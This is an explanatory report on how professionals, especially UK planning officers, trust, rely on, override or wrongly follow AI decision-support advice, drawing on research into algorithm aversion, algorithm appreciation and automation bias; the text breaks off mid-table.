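# How Professionals' Trust in AI Advice Affects Its Use in Public-Sector Planning and Other Expert Work

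## What do trust, reliance and aversion mean, and how are they measured?

A decision-support tool is software that gives a professional a score, forecast, summary or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Doctors, judges, social workers and town planners have all worked with such tools. Some are simple statistical formulas, and some of the newer ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A good tool does not guarantee good decisions, because professionals sometimes ignore good advice, follow bad advice or never open the tool. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists have studied why for decades, using several terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

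In the United Kingdom, a planning officer is a local government professional who assesses applications to build or alter buildings, or who prepares local plans. Officers often assess householder applications, which are requests for permission to alter or extend a single home. Suppose a couple applies to add a two-storey extension to the back of their house. The council's AI tool compares the drawings with local policy and recommends refusal because the extension would take too much light from the house next door. The officer, who has visited the street, was inclined to approve the application.

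This report distinguishes between trust, reliance, decision accuracy and adoption. Trust is an officer's willingness to depend on the tool despite the risk that it is wrong. Researchers usually measure this attitude by questionnaire. Reliance is how far the officer's decision moves towards the tool's advice. The accuracy of the final decision depends on the officer and the tool together. Adoption is whether the organisation installs the tool and its staff use it, as distinct from whether they follow its advice in a given case. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. For example, an officer who distrusts the tool may still follow its advice to refuse planning permission for an extension because the deadline is tomorrow and the tool has already drafted the reasons.

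The people who decide whether to adopt a tool are often not the ones who decide whether to rely on it. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) point out in *Computer Says No* that managers usually decide whether to introduce a tool, while the staff who must work with it have little say and remain responsible for the decisions. They cite earlier research on criminal courts and web newsrooms in which managers praised the new systems and employees avoided them as far as they could. A council can therefore report that it has adopted a tool that hardly anyone consults.

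### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Much of the vocabulary predates modern AI and comes from research on cockpits, alarms and industrial controls. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is operators voluntarily switching the automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that people stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, much of which they attributed to false alarms. When designers overlook how rare a danger is, most alarms are false and operators start to ignore them. Abuse is designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it, which can lead those people to misuse or disuse the automation.

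Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argued that trust plays a large part in whether people misuse or disuse automation. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Other researchers had defined it as an intention, or even as the act of depending on someone. Lee and See objected that this confuses the effect of trust with the effects of workload, self-confidence and other influences on behaviour. They proposed instead that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust, as they put it, guides reliance but does not completely determine it. For example, a planning officer may believe that an AI tool reads drawings accurately, feel comfortable depending on it, and intend to check its report on every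 application, but not open the report on a busy day.

This account centers on calibration, Lee and See's term for a match between trust and the system's real ability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds that ability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake by rejecting automated controllers that could have helped them.

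Lee and See added two refinements that matter for office software. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in tools' ability. Someone's trust has poor resolution if they trust a tool that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is whether a person's trust is tied to particular functions of a tool. A planning tool might measure distances on a drawing very well but judge the character of a conservation area badly, so an officer with a single overall opinion of the tool will be wrong about one or the other.

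People's answers also depend on the role they imagine for the tool. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 online participants three AI advisors and asked which, if any, they would use for a series of new tasks. Participants chose none of the three in 12% of cases when they would only consult the advisor, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. These choices were hypothetical and concerned everyday moral dilemmas, not office work. Still, if a survey asks staff whether they "trust AI" without naming a task, they will answer with different uses in mind.

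### How far advice moves an estimate

For forecasts and other numerical judgements, researchers measure reliance with an experiment known as the judge-advisor design. The participant, acting as judge, makes a first estimate alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final estimate. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers:

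weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a transport planner expects a new housing development to generate 200 car trips in the morning peak. The tool forecasts 300, and the planner settles on 230. The planner has moved 30 trips towards the tool's forecast, out of a gap of 100, so the weight of advice is 0.3. The weight is 0 if the planner ignores the advice and 1 if the planner adopts it fully. It can't be calculated when the advice equals the first estimate, because that would mean dividing by zero, and it becomes erratic when the two are close.

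It is tempting to read 0.3 as a sign of stubbornness. Whether it is depends on how accurate the planner and the tool are. Assume that neither leans high or low on average and that their errors are unrelated. The weight that minimises the expected squared error over many forecasts is then:

best weight = planner's error variance / (planner's error variance + tool's error variance)

If the planner and the tool are equally accurate, the best weight for the tool's advice is 0.5. If the tool's typical error is one and a half times the planner's, the ratio of their error variances is 2.25 to 1 and the best weight is about 0.31, almost exactly what the planner gave. If the planner's typical error is one and a half times the tool's, the best weight is about 0.69, and the planner is underusing good information. The calculation changes if both rely on the same outdated traffic survey, because their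 errors will then tend to coincide.

Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than equally good or worse human judgement, so a low weight alone does not establish it. A researcher would also need to test whether the planner would have moved further if a colleague with the same track record had suggested 300. People show algorithm appreciation when they give advice more weight if told it comes from an algorithm than if told it comes from a person. Experiments have found both patterns, and the proposed causes of aversion include seeing an algorithm err and being confident in one's own skill.

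*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared human advisors with assistants built on large language models in text conversations about reasoning questions. Participants went along with the assistants 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time. This is consistent with appreciation, but the assistants and the humans wrote their own arguments, so participants may have responded to better arguments rather than to the label.

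### Yes-or-no decisions

A planning officer who must approve or refuse an extension cannot move 30% of the way towards refusal. For decisions of this kind, researchers ask whether people rely on advice appropriately, which means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability*, a 2023 review of research on AI explanations, gave this as one common definition in a field that had not settled on any. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. An override is a decision by the professional that departs from the tool's recommendation, which improves the outcome in some cases and worsens it in others.

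Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, saw a problem with measuring reliance by how often people's final decisions are correct. If the officer would have approved the extension anyway and the tool recommends approval, a researcher can't tell from the final approval whether the officer relied on the tool. They therefore recorded each person's answer before showing the AI's advice, as in the judge-advisor design, and calculated two ratios from the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, among those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, among those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong.

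A hypothetical example with 100 applications shows how the ratios work. Each application has one right answer, and the officer records their own answer before seeing the advice.

| Who is right before the advice | Cases | What the officer does next | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and AI | 60 | Keeps the shared answer | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | Switches in 12, holds firm in 8 | 12 |
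| Only the officer | 10 | Holds firm in 7, switches in 3 | 7 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 79 |

Relative AI reliance is 12 out of 20, or 0.6, and relative self-reliance is 7 out of 10, or 0.7. The officer would have got 70 cases right working alone, 80 by always following the AI, and 90 by picking the right side in every disagreement. The officer actually got 79 right, nine more than working alone and one fewer than always following the AI.

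According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person does better than the AI only if they save more cases by rejecting bad advice than they lose by rejecting good advice. Here the officer saves 7 and loses 8. The researchers also proposed a much stricter definition of appropriate reliance, which requires the person and the AI together to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. The officer does not meet this standard, despite making nine more correct decisions than before.

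The officer and the AI disagree in 30 of the 100 cases. Because each decision is yes or no, one of them must be right whenever they disagree, and the AI is right in 20 of those cases and the officer in 10. So before anyone looks at the details of a disputed application, the AI is twice as likely to be right. Overriding it makes sense only if the officer has evidence about that particular case that is more than twice as likely to turn up when the officer is right as when the AI is. A garden wall that already blocks the neighbour's light, and that the tool had no data on, might be strong enough evidence, but a feeling that the design looks acceptable probably would not be.

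The officer in the example shows real discernment, holding firm in 70% of the disagreements where that is correct and in 40% of those where it is not. But the first rate is 1.75 times the second, just short of the factor of two required by the odds. If the officer had given way in two more of the 20 cases in which only the AI was right, the second rate would have been 30% and final accuracy would have been 81%.

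All this assumes that a wrong refusal and a wrong approval are equally serious, which a council might dispute. It also assumes that somebody knows how often the tool is right when it disagrees with staff. Few offices will know this, and the figure would change with a better model or a more experienced officer.

Other measures give different results for the same 100 cases. By the formulas in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), the officer's final answer agrees with the AI's in 85% of all cases, and the officer switches in 50% of the disagreements and gets 63% of them right. The rate of over-reliance depends heavily on which cases are counted. The AI is wrong in 20 cases, and the officer's final answer matches it in 13 of them, a rate of 65%. But in ten of those 13, the officer had already made the same mistake unaided. If researchers count only the cases in which the officer was right at first,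 the rate is 3 out of 10. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the broader count and ten used the narrower one, so published rates are often not comparable.

Automation bias means following automated advice, or missing a problem it fails to flag, despite available evidence that the advice is wrong. For example, a planning officer shows it by approving an extension because the tool raised no concern, even though the file contains a neighbour's letter about a blocked window. If nothing in the file could have exposed the error, the officer has over-relied on the tool but has not shown automation bias. Researchers link the bias to poor monitoring, among other causes.

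Selective adherence means following advice more when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes. For example, an officer might accept the tool's warnings about applications from one estate but dismiss similar warnings about another. The officer's overall rate of agreement with the tool could look ordinary, so researchers would have to compare the two groups of applications to see the pattern.

### What questionnaires, experiments, logs and outcomes can show

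Researchers can give a questionnaire to everyone in an office, including people who have never opened the tool, and it is the only one of these methods that asks directly about attitudes. However, it cannot show what people do. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of AI-mediated financial advice, recommended measuring trust and intended reliance separately and, where possible, checking stated intentions against whether people accept, reject or verify the advice.

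Advice experiments observe behaviour directly. Researchers assign participants to conditions at random, so they can tell what caused a change, and they know the right answers, so they can separate good reliance from bad. Without that separation, a reader could take a higher overall score for appropriate reliance to mean that people judged the advice better, even if they were no better at catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

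Experiments are less realistic than everyday professional work. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledged that asking for a first answer changes the task, since people who have already worked through a problem may cling to their own view or may scrutinise the advice more closely. Most professionals see the tool's output as soon as they open a file. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of their 22 studies used lay people or crowdworkers, and that seven simulated the AI instead of running a real one.

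Override logs appeal to managers because they record real professionals' decisions on real cases. A log can show how often officers depart from the recommendation, and whether that rate changes after training or differs between teams. But it usually doesn't record what the officer thought before seeing the recommendation. An officer who never overrides may be deferring to the tool, may have reached the same view independently each time, or may not be reading the reports at all. Chatbot conversation records have a similar gap. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they document what users write next but leave private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. An office could partly fill the gap in its override logs by having officers note a provisional view on a sample of applications before they open the tool's report.

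Telling a good override from a bad one requires outcome data, which in many fields arrive late or cover only some cases. In England, an applicant can appeal against a refusal but a neighbour has no equivalent right to appeal against an approval, so appeals will expose some wrongly refused extensions and hardly any wrongly approved ones. Two competent planning officers can also read the same policy differently, so a case may not have the single right answer that the 100-case example assumed.

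### How well stated trust predicts reliance

Trust scores do not appear to predict behaviour closely, so offices cannot use a trust survey alone to measure how much staff rely on AI advice. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low.

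A newer experiment found a stronger link. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 crowdworkers check eight factual claims with the help of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open language model far behind the leading systems of 2026. For each claim, participants could either use the AI's verdict or opt for more research. They used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Participants' trust scores correlated moderately (0.425) with their tendency to use the verdicts, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in reliance (0.425 squared). Participants with higher trust also made less use of the evidence they could open beside each verdict.

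The 0.425 correlation needs careful interpretation. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so their answers may partly describe how they had just behaved. The questionnaire also covered intentions as well as beliefs, and a later thesis that reprints the result, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), relabels the score "subjective reliance". If that label is right, the study correlated what people said about relying on the AI with what they did, and a fairly strong link is less surprising. A more serious problem is that Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations within each of their three experimental groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Three negative correlations could combine into a positive one if the groups differed sharply in both trust and reliance, but the study found no such differences, so a reversed sign somewhere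 seems the most likely explanation.

Other recent results are weaker. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of conversational AI, measured several kinds of trust and found that only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance. The standardised coefficient was 0.209, meaning that participants whose trust in its competence was one standard deviation higher scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on reliance. Participants' views before the conversation had a coefficient of 0.479, more than twice as large.

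Schemmer and colleagues found even smaller effects when 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The advice came from a support vector machine, a kind of text classifier much older than language models, and the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Participants who trusted the AI more switched to its correct answers slightly more often (a coefficient of 0.06) but resisted its wrong ones slightly less often (−0.05), so more trust did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

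People sometimes rely on AI systems they don't trust. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said that AI systems reasoned shallowly, were bad at mathematics and tended to invent facts. They still relied on them heavily, partly because asking a machine avoided the social barriers to asking a human expert.

Jones and colleagues tested when people's reliance on an assistant matches its actual accuracy. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants followed the accurate assistant no more often than the wrong one. Planning officers mostly work without such feedback, because a refusal can take months to be tested on appeal and most approvals are never tested.

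## Why do professionals reject advice that would improve their decisions?

Research on rejected advice began with the finding that simple formulas often predict at least as well as experts, yet most experts don't use them. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared expert and statistical predictions, such as how a student would do at college or whether a prisoner would break parole. A clinician or other expert weighed the facts in their head, while the statistical method combined them using an equation, a table or a simple count. The statistical method did at least as well in every study, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

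Some of these methods were crude. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois parolees, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left a sizeable share of cases undecided. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted first-year grades from aptitude scores, school records, personality tests, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation using only the aptitude score and school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

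Grove and several colleagues later published a full meta-analysis of 136 such studies in 2000. The formula did clearly better than the experts in 64 studies, about as well in another 64, and clearly worse in 8. "Clearly" meant a gap about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information used in the formula and more, and the formula never had more information than the experts. Experience and professional training made little difference to how well experts did against the formula.

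These studies compared experts working alone with formulas working alone, and the formulas were far simpler than the AI systems of 2026. Where the two perform equally well, an expert who takes the formula into account may well do better than either alone, because the expert and the formula will often make different errors. So the evidence shows that ignoring a formula usually wastes useful information, but not that experts should always defer to one.

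Businesses have shown a similar reluctance. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that used them made fewer errors, though this may be because better-run firms are more likely to use algorithms.

### What people do after seeing a model err

One explanation is that people abandon a model after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five experiments with 2,367 students and online workers, using ordinary statistical models.

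In the first experiment, 361 participants played the part of a business school admissions officer. They used eight facts about each past applicant to predict how successful that person had been, as a percentile among their classmates. They learned that analysts had built a statistical model from the same kind of data. The researchers split them at random into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the results, another saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the results, a third saw both their own and the model's, and the last skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the actual result.

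The model was the better bet for every group, and in this experiment it would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model perform chose it much less often than people who had not. Of those who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, most (83% across the five experiments) had seen the model make smaller errors, yet they still tended to bet on the human. Seeing the human's errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

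The effect was weaker when the model outperformed people by a wider margin. In two further experiments, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The correlation between seeing both forecasters perform and rejecting the model was 0.38 in the first admissions experiment, but 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline experiments. In the larger airline experiment, with 1,036 participants, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at people who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right. Of those who had not seen the model perform, 63% bet on it, compared with a smaller majority, 55%, of those who had.

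### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice. In its judge-advisor experiments, everyone doing a given task received the same advice, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of many people's earlier estimates.

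| Task | Participants | Weight of "algorithm" advice | Weight of "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast a song's chart position | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whether one person would like another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the third task, the researchers on average expected people to favour the human advice.

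People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 participants, the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people, while the human advice came from one of those people chosen at random. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's a weight of 0.24. Logg and colleagues argued that participants should have adopted the algorithm's advice outright, because an average of 314 estimates is normally much more accurate than one person's guess.

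Logg and colleagues also compared 70 people who worked in American national security, many of whom made forecasts as part of their jobs, with 301 lay people. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and gave probabilities for three events, including whether the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The lay people again gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, so they were reluctant to take advice in general more than they were averse to algorithms. They forecast about as accurately as the lay people when given human advice, but less accurately when given algorithmic advice.

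It is less certain how much accuracy the professionals lost by discounting good advice, because the comparison rests on three events and the advice about them was mixed. The advice gave a 20% chance that the carmaker Tesla would pass a delivery target, which Tesla missed. It gave a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyber attack, which were imposed just before the deadline, and a 54% chance of the British event, which happened. Logg and colleagues used a measure of error on which a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.5. The advice averaged about 0.68, so anyone who copied it would have done worse than by always answering 50%, although it could still help a person whose first forecasts were further off.

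### How both results can hold

Logg and colleagues' participants never found out how accurate the advice was. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also more confident in the model than in themselves before they saw any results, so people started out trusting the advice in both sets of experiments. How much people rely on a tool after seeing its results probably depends on how accurate it is. The admissions model missed by about 23 percentiles on average, and seeing those errors made people less willing to use it. By contrast, feedback led participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment to follow a consistently accurate language-model assistant more often.

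People are also less willing to choose an algorithm over their own judgement than over someone else's. Logg and colleagues gave the airline task from the earlier experiments to 403 people, none of whom saw any past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own.

How advisers are described also affects whose advice people follow. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, noticed that studies finding aversion to algorithms had usually compared an algorithm with a doctor or another expert, while studies finding appreciation had usually compared it with "other people". They then produced both results by changing only the descriptions and pictures of the advisers. In one experiment, the human was an online worker and the algorithm was an AI system with an impressive name, and both were said to have outscored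 most earlier participants. People moved 57% of the way towards the AI's suggestions and 45% towards the human's. In the next experiment, the humans were a group of experts with long experience and the algorithm was a compilation of online workers' answers. People moved 58% of the way towards the experts' suggestions and 45% towards the algorithm's.

A third experiment compared three descriptions of each kind of adviser and found that the choice of human made more difference than the choice of algorithm. The weight people gave to humans ranged from 0.41 for an online worker to 0.69 for a group of experts, while the weight they gave to algorithms ranged only from 0.51 to 0.61. These results need some caution because Hou and Jung discarded the data of 60% to 70% of participants in each experiment, mostly for failing attention checks or giving erratic answers. The suggestions were also fake,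 since a computer generated each one by raising or lowering the participant's first answer by a small random amount. The experiments therefore show what influences people, but not whether they were right to be influenced.

Later work has not found a general preference for either humans or algorithms. *In Praise of Computation* asked people to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings and found them about equally divided. Many became more favourable to the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their views.

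Planning officers work in conditions similar to those in which people rejected algorithmic advice. They compare the tool with their own judgement or an experienced colleague's, and they see at least its more obvious mistakes. Lay people's enthusiasm for an algorithm they have just started using therefore doesn't reliably predict how an experienced officer will treat one after six months of use.

### How strong is the evidence for each cause?

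*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) reviews the proposed causes of algorithm aversion, including a wish for control and a belief that an algorithm misses relevant facts. The evidence is much better for some causes than for others.

Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people tolerate errors less from a model than from a human. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one. Differences in expectations may explain part of this. In the large airline experiment, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. Those who had seen only the model's results estimated 15 for the model, and those who had seen only their own estimated 8 for themselves. Both estimates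 were roughly half what inexperienced people expected, but still well above the true figures of 6 for the model and 2 for people. The drop was larger for the model because people had expected more of it. If the same happens in offices, users will lose more confidence in a tool after its first visible mistake if the supplier has oversold it.

The evidence is stronger that confidence in their own skill leads people to reject advice, because one experiment changed that confidence. Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than 5 percentiles. These participants became more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and they chose the model less often than participants paid under stricter rules. A 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen found that, among people with real expertise, those who knew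 more about a subject relied less on a decision rule and performed worse as a result. Grove and Meehl also found that experience did little to improve experts' accuracy relative to a formula.

Many people also believe that a case has features a model can't detect. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare themselves with the model on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equally good and higher scores favoured the human. Participants rated themselves 3.55 at detecting exceptions among business school applicants and about 3 among states. Professionals can have more specific reasons for this belief. Sunstein and Gaffe describe a study of corporate IT support staff who went against an algorithm when they foresaw that its advice would cause trouble elsewhere in the company's systems. Longer-serving staff thought they knew of side effects that the algorithm didn't account for, and some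 of them may have been right.

The evidence that algorithms threaten professional identity is weaker. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that specialists may resist admitting that an algorithm does better because it would mean their own expertise is not so special. They cite research finding aversion among experienced knowledge workers. But long experience also brings confidence and knowledge of unusual cases, which could also explain the aversion. A better test would describe the same tool to some staff as an assistant and to others as a replacement, then compare how closely each group followed its advice.

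Professionals may also reject advice because they fear blame. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Shaffer and others in which people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting a person. That gives a doctor or a planning officer a motive to avoid the tool, but it does not show that they act on it. Fear of blame can also lead people to follow the algorithm, since a cautious junior employee may think that is safer for their career. Much will depend on whether managers ask officers to justify overriding the algorithm or agreeing with it.

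Finally, some people want to decide for themselves. Sunstein and Gaffe cite an experiment in which participants gave up money to make their own choices, and other experiments have found that people accept a forecast more readily when they can modify it. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment, keeping control by betting on oneself cost an average of only 40 cents out of a possible $10. Accepting a slightly worse result to keep control is reasonable for someone planning their own holiday or investments, but it is harder to defend when an official makes the choice and an applicant bears the consequences.

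### When rejecting advice makes sense

Rejecting advice is clearly a mistake only if the advice would have led to a better decision. Sunstein and Gaffe distinguish between cases in which the algorithm is known to outperform people, cases in which people do better, and cases in which nobody knows which does better. A professional who resists a tool may be in any of these situations.

Professionals may have relevant information that the model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues ruled this out by giving participants and the model the same facts. That made the study a clean test of bias, but it is unlike a planning office, where the officer has visited the street. Grove and Meehl provide evidence against assuming that extra information usually helps, since most of the experts they studied had more information than the statistical methods used but rarely made better predictions. However, these results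 are averages over many cases and could hide a few in which one fact was decisive. For example, a planning officer might know that the window an extension would darken lights a stairwell, not a bedroom. Professionals also differ in skill. Sunstein and Gaffe cite research on bail decisions in which an algorithm did better than 90% of judges but worse than the top 10%.

The tool's goal may also be too narrow. Sunstein and Gaffe describe ride-sharing drivers who ignored an algorithm's advice about where to wait for passengers, particularly when it conflicted with their own experience. The algorithm was designed to make the best use of all the drivers together, so a driver could sensibly have ignored it to protect their own income. A planning tool could accurately predict whether a refusal would survive an appeal but leave out things an officer must consider, such as the effect on a neighbour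 who has no right of appeal.

Often nobody knows how accurate the tool is on local cases. A supplier may have tested it on applications from other councils, where housing and policies differ. Until someone checks it against local decisions, an officer can't tell how much weight its advice deserves, and giving it little at first may be ordinary caution.

To tell good judgement from bias, a study could start with Schemmer and colleagues' method of comparing people's first answers with the advice. The study's standard for a right answer has to cover everything the professional is responsible for, including what the tool was not built to predict. Before learning the outcome, the professional should also write down any fact the tool lacked, because it is easy to find a good reason afterwards.

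Suppose officers override a tool's approve-or-refuse recommendation in 60 cases, and an independent panel later judges each case without knowing who recommended what. The panel finds that the officers were right in 27 cases and the tool in 33, so overriding appears to have done slightly more harm than good. But in 20 of the cases the officer had noted a specific fact missing from the tool's data, and the officer was right in 15 of those. In the other 40, the officer was right only 12 times. The office would do best to keep allowing overrides based on a specific missing fact and to question the rest. If it looked only at the total and told officers to stop overriding, it would lose the 15 correct decisions that were based on facts missing from the tool's data.

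## Why do professionals follow AI advice that is wrong?

Professionals also make the opposite mistake of accepting advice that contradicts the evidence in front of them. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the tool did not flag it. Suppose a planning tool mistakes a bathroom window for a bedroom window and recommends refusing an extension. An officer makes an error of commission by refusing it even though the drawings label the room as a bathroom. If the tool's report leaves out a protected tree and the officer therefore approves an extension that would destroy it, that is an error of omission.

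### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

The classic experiment comes from aviation, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published it in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to the American space agency NASA, describes how 80 students each completed eight short flights on a simple simulator. The students steered with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

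The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They could have caught every one of these errors by glancing at the map or gauges. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

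Airline pilots made similar mistakes in simulated flights. Researchers reminded them that the cockpit had five other indicators of fire, then displayed a false engine-fire message. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), yet in a questionnaire afterwards they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots describing their decisions often "remembered" cues that they had expected but that had not appeared. A manager who asks staff whether they checked a recommendation may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

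### Why people stop checking

Attention partly explains why professionals follow wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system. Researchers had usually treated these as separate problems, but Parasuraman and Manzey explained both with one model based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Skitka's students had to steer throughout, and those with the aid neither steered better nor found the work easier.

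People may also search less when a tool has not pointed anything out. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment that tracked specialists' eyes as they read mammograms. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers spent less time looking at it. The median share of these cancers they found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, cautions that the experiment had only ten readers and an unusually high share of AI errors. Still, the eye-tracking data suggest that the readers relied on the AI to show them where to look.

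Another possible cause is anchoring, which means starting from the first answer one sees and adjusting too little. Anchoring doesn't require any special trust in AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This fits anchoring, but it could also reflect a general habit of deferring to advice.

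A tool's good record can make checking seem wasteful. If an officer needs 20 minutes to check a recommendation and the tool is wrong once in 100 cases, finding each error will take about 33 hours of checking. That time would be hard to justify for garden sheds, but not for buildings that could flood.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues show how a good record can mislead people. Participants who received feedback relied far more on an assistant that had been right four times in a row than on one that had been wrong four times. The researchers measured this reliance on a fifth question, where both assistants argued against the participant's most confident correct answer. Feedback taught participants which assistant was more reliable, but it also made them more likely to follow that assistant when it was wrong.

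People may also feel that the tool shares responsibility for the result. Skitka's students made more errors if they agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. This resembles social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when a group shares a task. In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs made about as many errors of each kind as people working alone.

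Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. But the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. The correlation may exist because careful pilots both check more and feel more accountable.

### What experience protects against

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system,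 but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

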